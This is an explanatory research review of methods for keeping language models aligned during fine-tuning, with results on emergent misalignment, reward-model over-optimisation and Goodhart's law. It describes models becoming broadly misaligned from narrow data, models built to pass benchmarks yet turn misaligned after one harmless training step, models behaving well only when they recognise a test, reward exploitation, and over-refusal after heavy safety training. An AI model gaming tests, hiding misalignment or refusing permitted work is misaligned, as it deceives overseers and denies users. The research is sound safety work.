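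Appropriate task data can also cause misalignment that standard questions miss. Bakman and colleagues trained models on examples in which choosing by sex is appropriate, such as breeding farm animals. Misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, but the same models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions no more than 1.8% of the time. In their privacy experiment, about 50 good examples were enough to bring misalignment back to its original level. The examples and the test came from the same set of generated privacy questions, so the test shows that the repair worked on similar questions, but not whether the models had picked up some other problem.

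Testing whether a model helps with harmful requests can miss misalignment. Rao and colleagues ran one such test, StrongReject, on models that gave harmful answers to harmless questions, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that any single misalignment rate also depends on the judge, the cut-off and the choice of prompts. Its benchmark compares each model with its original version and uses prompts from outside the training subject, but the paper can't rule out that some test items were in the pretraining data of the open models it tested.

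*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) points out that, in the extreme case, someone could add every item of a fixed benchmark to a model's training data, so that the model passes the benchmark but becomes misaligned after one more training step on harmless data. The paper also proves that no test of a model's outputs can rule out this kind of fragility, because two models can give identical outputs and still respond differently to training.

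For example, a tiny model could have the output b · a · x, where a and b are trainable numbers. The output is the same for a = b = 1 as for a = 10 and b = 0.1. But a small gradient step changes the output in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the same step has about fifty times the effect in the second case. The paper's models were deliberately trained to be fragile, and the paper does not claim that ordinary training produces such models.

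For ordinary fine-tuning, the practical difficulty is choosing which cues to test. A developer who knows the data includes insecure code can test with code, but one who doesn't know which data is bad is unlikely to guess that a request for a Python string matters. Dubiński and colleagues suggest broadening the standard tests or using tools that search for unintended behaviour linked to patterns in the training data.

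ContextLift suggests a simple version of such a search. A developer could put sentences from random training prompts in front of the standard questions and see whether the answers get worse. The developer wouldn't need to know which examples are bad, but the search would miss cues that are not in the prompts.

The developer should not use the same kind of sentences for both training and testing. Mai and Kaczér acknowledge that their test sentences differed from the sentences added to the good examples but covered the same subjects. Their low rates are therefore good evidence about users who mention security, legal or medical matters, but weaker evidence about other cues. A stronger test would use cues that resemble the training data but don't appear in the added sentences, such as an unusual answer format or a system prompt.

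## Can the same limited data be used better?

Mixed fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the good responses in its proxy data. A developer can also use that data to measure how far the model has moved from the original, or to decide which part of an update to leave out. Azarbal and colleagues compared mixing with six alternatives in their medical and arithmetic experiments. Five use the proxy data differently, and the sixth, Safe LoRA, needs no data.

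### Keeping the model close to the original

With a KL penalty on the proxy data, the loss is

L = L_task + β · E[KL(p(·|x) ‖ p₀(·|x))]

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy of the original, β is a weight, and E is an average over the proxy prompts x. The targets are the original model's probabilities, so the model in training doesn't have to learn the wording of the proxy responses.

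Representation matching applies the same idea to the model's activations:

L = L_task + β · E[(1/N) Σ ‖h_l(x) − h₀_l(x)‖²]

The sum runs over the model's N layers, and h_l(x) and h₀_l(x) are the activations at layer l in the new and original models. This constraint is stricter because a model could give the same output probabilities with different activations.

The KL penalty and mixing can have different effects even on identical prompts. Suppose a proxy response continues "So long and thanks for" with "your", which the imaginary four-word model in the first section gave a probability of 0.15. Mixing pushes "your" towards 1 and the other three words towards 0, even if fine-tuning hasn't changed the model yet. The KL penalty has no effect until task training shifts the four probabilities, and then it pulls them all back towards their original values.

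This difference matters most when the proxy responses are flawed, as some of the HHH responses were, because mixing trains the model to produce them. However, a KL penalty can only preserve good behaviour that the original model already has. If the original model agrees with users who misname a capital city, a KL penalty on those prompts preserves the sycophancy.

### Would mixing work as well with the model's own responses?

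The commenter who had questioned the HHH data of Azarbal and colleagues was also surprised that the KL penalty did so much better than mixing. If the original model had written the proxy responses, the commenter argued, the penalty should amount to little more than a larger share of HHH data. The mathematics supports this. For responses y sampled from the original model,

E[−log p(y|x)] = KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p(·|x)) + H(p₀(·|x))

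The left side is the average mixing loss. H is the entropy of the original model's responses, which training cannot change, so minimising the mixing loss also minimises the KL divergence. This KL divergence takes the two models in the opposite order from the penalty above, but this makes little difference while the models are similar. The number of samples matters more, because the equation holds for an average over many responses, and a model that sees only one response per prompt can memorise it.

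One of the researchers replied that the gap probably arose because the HHH responses were off-policy. The team had not tested this, so it is unclear from the results how much of the advantage comes from the KL penalty and how much from using the original model as the target.

Later experiments provide only indirect evidence. Kaczér and colleagues found that mixing in the model's own responses reduced misalignment no more than mixing in ready-made ones, but they did not try a KL penalty on the same prompts.

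*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* examine whether it matters who wrote the responses in the task data. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that a model forgets more of its earlier abilities when its responses to the new task diverge further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses reached the same task performance as ordinary fine-tuning with less divergence. Even a simple method that rewarded correct responses and ignored wrong ones did this. An off-policy method, which trained on responses the model had not written, moved the model further even though it also learned from wrong responses. The advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own responses.

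*Retaining by Doing* (2025) adds that responses generated only once, by the original model, are not enough to prevent forgetting, but that generating new ones at every pass through the data reduced it substantially. Neither paper's result directly shows how the model's own responses would work as proxy data. A developer also can't easily get on-policy task data for behaviour that the original model almost never produces, such as harmful medical advice.

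### Projecting the task gradient

A gradient gives the direction in parameter space that increases a loss fastest, and training moves the opposite way. Gradient projection compares the task gradient g_T with the gradient g_A on the proxy data and removes the part of g_T that lies along g_A:

g′ = g_T − [(g_T · g_A) / ‖g_A‖²] · g_A

Real gradients rarely separate cleanly by behavior, but suppose one parameter controls skill at arithmetic and another controls how readily the model agrees with users. If the task gradient is (4, 2) and the alignment gradient is (0, −1), the projected gradient is (4, 0). This step can still improve the model's arithmetic without making it more agreeable.

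A small projected update leaves the loss on the proxy data unchanged, but it guarantees nothing about other situations. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's update separately after the projection, so the actual step may not be exactly at right angles to g_A.

The idea comes from research on learning several tasks without interference. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that such methods usually take two to three times as much computation as ordinary training, because every step also needs gradients for the other tasks. It proposes selecting, before training, task data whose gradients are already at right angles to those of the tasks to be protected.

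Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) combined projection with a KL penalty in *SafeGrad*. Their method projects the task gradient only when it conflicts with the alignment gradient (g_T · g_A < 0), and then adds the alignment gradient to the update. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on 1,000 examples that mixed sentiment classification of film reviews with harmful requests and harmful answers. The proxy data was 100 harmful requests with safe responses. The table gives results when 20% of the training examples were harmful.

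| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.10 | 94.38 |
| Mixing | 32.70 | 93.81 |
| Projection, cross-entropy on proxy data | 11.70 | 93.69 |
| Projection, KL on proxy data | 4.40 | 93.46 |

The last two rows compare cross-entropy with KL on the same proxy data. The gap between them was wider with less data. When 10% of the training examples were harmful and there were only ten proxy examples, the model gave harmful answers 31.50% of the time with cross-entropy and 4.60% with KL. Yi and colleagues explain that cross-entropy teaches only the particular words of a refusal, whereas the original model's probabilities also contain information about which other words are safe.

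The benefit of projection itself is less certain. The method uses a batch of proxy examples at every step, which probably gives the proxy data far more influence than mixing does. That extra influence could account for some of the improvement from 32.70% to 11.70%. The proxy data and test prompts also came from the same collection of harmful requests, so the results provide little evidence about general alignment. The amount of computation roughly doubled with cross-entropy and nearly quadrupled with KL.

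### Learning from pairs of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a better response y⁺ and a worse response y⁻ to the same prompt. Azarbal and colleagues added its loss to the task loss:

L = L_task − E[log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))]

Δ is log p(y|x) − log p₀(y|x), the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Before training, Δ is zero for both responses, so the DPO term is 0.69. With β = 1, if the better response's log-probability rises by 1 and the worse one's falls by 1, the term drops to 0.13.

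DPO may have suited the HHH data because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses. If both are mediocre but one is more honest, DPO mainly rewards the honesty, while mixing trains the model on everything in the better response.

*Emergent Alignment* (2026) also combines an ordinary task loss with DPO, and reports that training on good responses alone did not keep its models aligned. The method needs extra test runs and a set of paired examples, but it lengthened fine-tuning by only about 3%. The paper suggests that misaligned models occupy a very small region of parameter space, which training can easily avoid once the region is detected. This is hard to reconcile with Soligo and Turner's finding that broad misalignment is an easy and robust solution. The failure of good examples alone also conflicts with the mixing results of Kaczér and colleagues, so negative examples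 are probably helpful in some setups but not essential.

### Constraining the adapters

Safe LoRA changes a LoRA update after training has finished. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start with the difference between an aligned model's weights and an unaligned model's weights in each layer:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

In practice, they use a developer's published chat model and the base model behind it. They then multiply the LoRA update ΔW by a matrix built from V:

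C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. If the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW is below a threshold, CΔW replaces ΔW in that layer. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed this in about 11% of layers and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in up to 35%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the corrected Llama-2 model had an average harmfulness score of 1.055 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 is safest.

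C is a fast approximation to the exact projection V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but the two can behave quite differently. If V is square and invertible, the exact projection leaves every update unchanged, whereas for a V with 0.2 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the approximation turns an update of (1, 1) into about (0.18, 0.04). Some of Safe LoRA's protection could therefore come from shrinking the update rather than pointing it in a safer direction.

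O-LoRA keeps separate adapters for different tasks at right angles to each other. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, designed it for models that learn one task after another. In the notation used earlier, where an adapter changes a matrix by BA, Azarbal and colleagues adapted it roughly as

L = L_task + λ · Σ (O_jk)², with O = B_alignᵀ B_task

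One adapter learns the proxy data and the other learns the task. The penalty is zero when every column of one B matrix is at right angles to every column of the other. In the original experiments, a T5 model that learned several text-classification tasks in turn averaged 75.8% accuracy with O-LoRA, compared with 43.7% when all the tasks shared one adapter.

That success did not carry over to alignment, where O-LoRA performed so poorly that Azarbal and colleagues left it off their plots. They suggest that preserving alignment may differ from preserving skill at a narrow task. Another likely reason is that an adapter trained on a few hundred good examples captures only what the model learned from those examples. Most of the model's alignment is in its original weights, which the penalty does not protect.

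### Which methods did best?

Azarbal and colleagues plotted a trade-off curve for each method, showing the best combinations of task performance and general alignment it reached across different settings. In the medical experiment, the KL penalty and DPO had the best curves. The researchers controlled for the total number of samples DPO used, which made the comparison fairer to the other methods. Training longer with the KL penalty improved the trade-off further. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods on the plot, but developers can apply it to a finished model.

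In the sycophancy experiment, gradient projection had the best combination of skill and alignment. It has no weight to vary, so it appears as a single point instead of a curve. The KL penalty and representation matching also looked promising. Safe LoRA did too badly to include. The researchers suspect this is because the difference between a chat model and its base model represents traits like refusal but not resistance to sycophancy, since chat training probably increases sycophancy.

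The confidence intervals in the sycophancy experiment are too wide to justify choosing projection over the KL penalty. Only the KL penalty did well in both experiments, but even its best settings did not remove the trade-off.

### When a KL penalty blocks learning

Kaczér and colleagues used a KL penalty with almost the same formula, but they computed it on the task data. Their model therefore had to learn new responses to the task prompts while staying close to its old responses to them. The table shows the effect on the 7B model trained on bad medical advice.

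| Weight of KL penalty | Misaligned, general questions (%) | Misaligned, medical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 53.43 |
| 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

By the time the penalty had removed most of the general misalignment, the model had also lost much of the narrow behaviour. Soligo and Turner avoided this by computing their penalty on advice in other subjects. These results therefore count against a KL penalty computed on the task data, but not against the version Azarbal and colleagues used.

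Kaczér and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, with its weight at 0.1, on harmless tasks, including arithmetic with redefined operators. In the first version, plus means multiply and multiply means plus, so "4 + 2" equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three redefined versions, while the model with the KL penalty scored 0% to 1%, the same as before training. With the usual meanings, the model with the penalty scored 48.20%, compared with 37.00% for ordinary fine-tuning, so the penalty hurt accuracy only when the right answers contradicted what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

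The penalty did no harm on Faroese questions, where the model scored 44.55% with it and 41.60% without it. The original model scored zero here too, so a low starting score can't explain why a task is hard to learn under a KL penalty. The Faroese answers are passages from a text supplied with the question, and copying one may conflict less with the model's existing behavior than giving a plus sign a new meaning. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would impair learning on real tasks. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 90.66% to 87.66%.

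Their version of representation matching barely changed anything. After training on bad medical advice, misalignment on general questions was 20.21% with it and 19.75% without, and the narrow behaviour was also unaffected. The constraint may have been too weak at the weights they tried.

A penalty could interfere less with the task if it covered only the features linked to misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to identify such features, then penalises the model when fine-tuning pushes them beyond their original level in the harmful direction. It does not penalise other changes. But the paper also reports that misalignment can return if training continues long enough.

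### Adding the bad trait during training

Two other methods reduce misalignment by temporarily making the model more inclined to misbehave while it trains. The first, preventive persona-vector steering, works on its activations. Kaczér and colleagues had the model answer questions under an "evil" system prompt and a helpful one, and took the difference between its average activations at one layer as the persona vector e. During training they replaced the activations h at that layer with

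h′ = h + α · e

where α sets the strength. The vector already supplies the bad trait, so training has less need to build it into the weights. After training, the developer removes the vector.

On the 7B model, this reduced general misalignment by an average of 96.6%, but it usually weakened the narrow behaviour too. With medical data and α = 5, misaligned answers to medical questions fell from 51.73% to 29.67%. Lowering α to 1.5 kept that rate at 49.53% and still cut general misalignment from 19.75% to 1.46%, but this setting worked much less well with legal advice.

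Steering did no harm on the redefined arithmetic and improved the Faroese score to 48.80%, but it prevented learning in the mathematics experiment with reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 66.33% before training, 66.00% after training with α = 1, and 38.33% with α = 5. One possible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training responses, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning they are fixed in advance. If steering makes the model's responses bad, the model has few successes to learn from.

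The second method, inoculation prompting, needs no proxy data and no change to the model's activations. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it with system prompts that request the unwanted trait during training only. The loss on a response y to a prompt x changes from −log p(y|x) to

L = −log p(y | s, x)

where s is the added prompt. In one demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits. With the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English, often still in capitals. When they inoculated against capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

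Tan and colleagues think this works because the prompt makes the trait less surprising. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability p of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.95 with it. By the rule given earlier, the gradient on that word's raw score has size 1 − p, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The example then does little to make the model speak Spanish in general, but it can still teach the model to write in capitals, which the prompt doesn't make more likely. In an experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then also worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association with capitals worked less well.

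Using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training substantially reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking, and on unpopular tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. The content of the prompt mattered. On insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded one that described only writing code for users did not. This also explains why the models Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching did not become broadly misaligned, since the request already accounted for the code being insecure.

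Kaczér and colleagues got more modest results with a nearly identical prompt. On their 7B model, misalignment after medical training fell only from 19.75% to 9.75%, though the model kept all of its narrow behaviour. On the 32B model it fell from 35.42% to 5.79%, but misaligned answers to medical questions also dropped, from 64.33% to 44.59%. Inoculation did no harm in the mathematics experiment, where accuracy was 91.00%.

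The developer has to know roughly which trait to name, and small changes in wording can matter. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning "malice" worked better than prompts that only mentioned being "evil". Inoculating against one trait can also affect another, as when the prompt about Spanish made GPT-4.1 somewhat worse at learning to use capitals. *Conditional misalignment* showed that later prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt can still bring the bad behaviour back.

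## How does this compare with the classic Goodhart failures in training?

A model that fits its proxy data and still misbehaves elsewhere looks like an example of Goodhart's law. In the best-studied example in language-model training, developers train a model to earn high scores from a second model, and beyond some point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. The two failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not work for the other.

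### From monetary targets to university audits

In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an online account written in Goodhart's voice, describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

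According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated Goodhart's remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Strathern's version comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The original explanation doesn't carry over directly to a proxy dataset, because training examples can't change their behaviour to meet a target the way banks and universities can.

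### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest proxy value also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to unusual conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer.
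- In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who alters students' marks raises the marks without anyone learning more.
- In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

The extremal variant arguably fits a proxy dataset, because Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with prediction outside the observed sample and mention too few observations as one cause. But extremal failures appear when the proxy takes an extreme value, whereas a proxy dataset can fail at an ordinary loss. In the earlier example with two adjustable numbers, the same proxy loss came with very different amounts of misalignment, depending on how training reached it.

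This makes the causal variant a better fit. Training can lower the loss on the capital-city corrections without making the model more honest in general, much as the teacher can raise marks without teaching.

A developer could test this explanation, because causal failures require someone to intervene on the proxy, while regressional and extremal failures need only selection. The developer would train many models without the proxy data and pick the one with the lowest proxy loss, then train another model on the proxy data until it reached the same loss. If the picked model behaved better in new situations, the intervention would be the cause of the difference. The experiments on mixed fine-tuning did not include this comparison.

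Regressional Goodhart matters when developers choose between finished models. In the learning-rate experiments by Zhang and colleagues, for example, a developer who picked the run that scored best on the 24 standard prompts would mostly have been choosing based on noise. Adversarial Goodhart would require a model that pursues its own goals and behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. The small fine-tuning experiments show no sign of this, but test awareness makes it harder to rule out in the most capable models.

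### Over-optimising a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train the assistant to earn high scores from it. Because the reward model learned from a limited number of comparisons, it overrates some responses, and harder optimisation makes the assistant produce more of them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the higher-scoring one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised an assistant for the proxy score and tracked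 its gold score.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the assistant itself. Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the assistant's original behaviour as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R, which starts at zero, followed these curves:

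best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly over-optimisation cancels the gain.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n score is d − 0.1d², which peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. These numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion responses to each prompt. With 1,000 responses, d is about 2.4 and the gold score is about 1.8. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

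The values of β for the two methods are not comparable. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at about d = 8,100. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve peaks at about 1.36 when d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. The formula can't be exact near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Simple noise in the proxy doesn't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance. Responses that score 4 points above average on the proxy are then 2 points above average on the gold score. The gold score rises only half as fast, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, in which optimisation leads to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy might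 keep rewarding length after the answers had become too long.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. A single pass over four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while four passes over the same comparisons made no difference to it. Larger proxy models were also more robust. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

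### What newer work has found

The same problem appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that, like DPO, learn directly from pairs of responses. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain.

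Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, investigated how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the gain in gold score over the original assistant satisfies

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the limit. If the comparisons are the limiting factor and p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%. Allowing a larger KL divergence without more data would not raise it at all, and would risk over-optimisation.

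The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data M, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score. A curve based on log M fit almost as well, but a straight line in M explained only 57.1%.

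This is good evidence that the benefit of more comparisons diminishes quickly. But every increase in M also added new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its variety. The coloured-points experiment on proxy data has the same problem.

### When a KL penalty fails

Developers often use a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that its protection depends on the reward model's errors. They write the reward as

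U = V + X

where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. The important property is the tail of X, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose a response has an error above t with probability 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. If the assistant learns to produce them 1% of the time, its average reward rises by at least 10, while its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.08. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 responses would also raise the reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.00015. Neither gain requires the other responses to improve. With a light tail, where the probability of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses would require a KL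 divergence of about 9.9.

Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, an assistant can have an arbitrarily high reward and a KL divergence close to zero while being no more useful than the original. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error and the true value are instead light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit.

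The theorem shows that such bad solutions exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the reward by less than 0.03. A bounded reward would also prevent catastrophic Goodhart. However, the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of true value, so the reassuring theorem may not apply to them. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training with imperfect rewards has worked so well.

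Azarbal and colleagues trained their models to fit fixed task examples, so no single response could earn an enormous reward. But they computed their penalty on proxy data, so it doesn't measure changes on other prompts. Even on the proxy prompts, a low KL divergence can hide rare misbehaviour. If harmful answers to a prompt go from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the divergence is only about 0.04.

### A learned score and a fixed set of examples

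| | Reward model | Proxy dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for good behaviour | a learned score for any response | a fixed set of good responses |
| Main source of error | wrong scores for unusual responses | situations the examples leave out |
| What training does | searches for high-scoring responses | fits the given responses |
| True objective | rises, then falls | mostly fails to improve |
| What more data repairs | wrong scores, with diminishing returns | missing situations, if the new examples cover them |

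A reward model can score any response, even one that nobody has checked. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning search these responses for high scores, so they tend to find scoring errors that would rarely appear in ordinary use. Fitting a proxy dataset involves no such search, and if the examples are good, reproducing them does no harm in itself. The misbehaviour comes from the task data, and the proxy data fails to prevent it.

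This difference also explains why the true objective changes differently in the two cases. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the optimisation itself made the gold score rise and then fall. General alignment usually starts high because the original model already behaves well, and training on the task data lowers it. Azarbal and colleagues recovered some alignment by giving the proxy data more weight. In the theorem on λ, extra weight likewise reduces one source of error without changing the others, so the benefit should level off rather than reverse.

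In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Over-optimised reward models show the strong form, while most failures of proxy data look like the weak form.

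There are exceptions where fitting the good examples did make behaviour worse elsewhere, as in Baines and colleagues' experiment with an invented programming language and in over-refusal after heavy safety training.

Developers can more easily tell what new data to collect when they train with a reward model, because the assistant's own responses show where the scores need checking. They can collect judgements on those responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that doing this in k equal stages adds β · d · log k to the final gold score, if α and β stay the same. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the gold score was zero at d = 7.4. With four stages, it would be about 5.1. Fine-tuning on a proxy dataset doesn't show developers what data to add, because the failures occur on prompts that training never uses. Developers have to look for those failures separately and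 then add examples.

Some uses of proxy data are closer to the reward-model case. The DPO loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the better and worse responses, so training can widen it further than the pairs justify. DPO did well in Azarbal and colleagues' medical experiment, but longer training might have reduced the benefit. Jagadeesh and colleagues' reinforcement learning on beneficial traits also relied on scores, which a model might learn to exploit.

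### Is it just overfitting?

In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that overfitting is an instance of Goodhart's law. Developers want a model to do well on new cases but have to train it on a sample, which serves as a proxy. At first, performance improves on both. Then performance on new cases levels off, and with further training it often gets worse, even as the fit to the sample keeps improving. Sohl-Dickstein calls this last stage the strong version of Goodhart's law and also sees it in institutions. For example, schools that concentrate on standardised tests may teach fewer broadly useful skills.

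Sohl-Dickstein illustrates the argument by fitting curves to ten points. A model with 4 parameters cannot pass through every point, but it gives a smooth approximation. A model with 10 parameters passes through all of them but swings wildly in between, while one with 10,000 fits them all and stays smooth. The error between the points is greatest when the model is only just large enough to fit the data.

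A language model with billions of parameters and a few hundred good examples to fit resembles the largest of these models. It can fit the examples without doing anything extreme elsewhere, so the task data determines its other behaviour. This again suggests the weak form of the law. Sohl-Dickstein's proposed remedies include early stopping, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that it worked much better for insecure code than for bad medical advice.

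Gao and colleagues also treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is a score on a finite sample. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* favours a narrower use of the name, objecting that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about and that any natural definition including it would be very broad. A sceptic could similarly object that proxy data doesn't need the name, because machine learning already uses "distribution shift" for the problem of a model training on a few situations and failing in others.

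*Constructing Goodhart* gives another reason to use the name carefully. It points out that it is surprisingly hard to build a simple model in which optimising an almost-correct proxy gives worse results than not optimising at all. If noise is the only problem, more optimisation usually still helps on average.

The sceptic seems right about the mechanism. Overfitting in the usual sense would show up as poor results on held-back examples from the proxy dataset, but a model can do well on those and still be misaligned elsewhere. Distribution shift describes this better, but it doesn't alone explain why a score on a set of questions becomes less informative once a model has trained on them. Goodhart's law describes that change, which matters when a developer chooses test data.

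### Train on the measure or keep it for testing?

A developer with a good measure of alignment can train on it or hold it out as a test. Those who favour holding it out argue that a misaligned model may need only a small change in its parameters to pass, and that training on the measure could make that change while leaving the rest of the misalignment in place. If the developer holds the measure out, a failed test is still informative, and they can discard the model and try again.

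The opposing argument is that training on the measure may make an aligned model more likely in the first place. Bayes' rule shows how to weigh the two effects:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Suppose that without training on the measure, 10% of runs produce an aligned model, and that aligned models pass the test 90% of the time and misaligned models 10% of the time. Then 9% of runs produce an aligned model that passes and another 9% produce a misaligned model that passes, so half of the models that pass are aligned. Since 18% of runs pass, the developer needs between five and six runs on average to get a model that passes.

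Now suppose the developer trains on the measure and every model passes. The test no longer distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones, so the chance of alignment is the share of runs that produce an aligned model. If training on the measure has raised this share from 10% to 60%, the developer is better off and needs only one run. If it has raised the share to only 30%, keeping the measure for testing would have been better.

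The developer can't tell which case applies from the same measure. Anthropic's training on imitation honeypots seems to have done little for general alignment, and the company could detect this only because it also ran a broader audit.

Discarding failed models also has limits. Few developers can afford to repeat a large training run five or six times. Runs of the same method are likely to share faults, so each failure is evidence that the method rarely produces aligned models. A later pass should therefore count for less. A developer who tries many methods and keeps whichever passes is selecting on the test, which brings back the regressional problem.

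A cheaper option is to use the measure on small trial runs to choose a method, then test the final model with something else. A developer could also divide the available data, training on some kinds of good behaviour and testing on others that differ in subject and format. But Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores on different alignment tests are only weakly correlated, so the developer would need to keep back several different tests.
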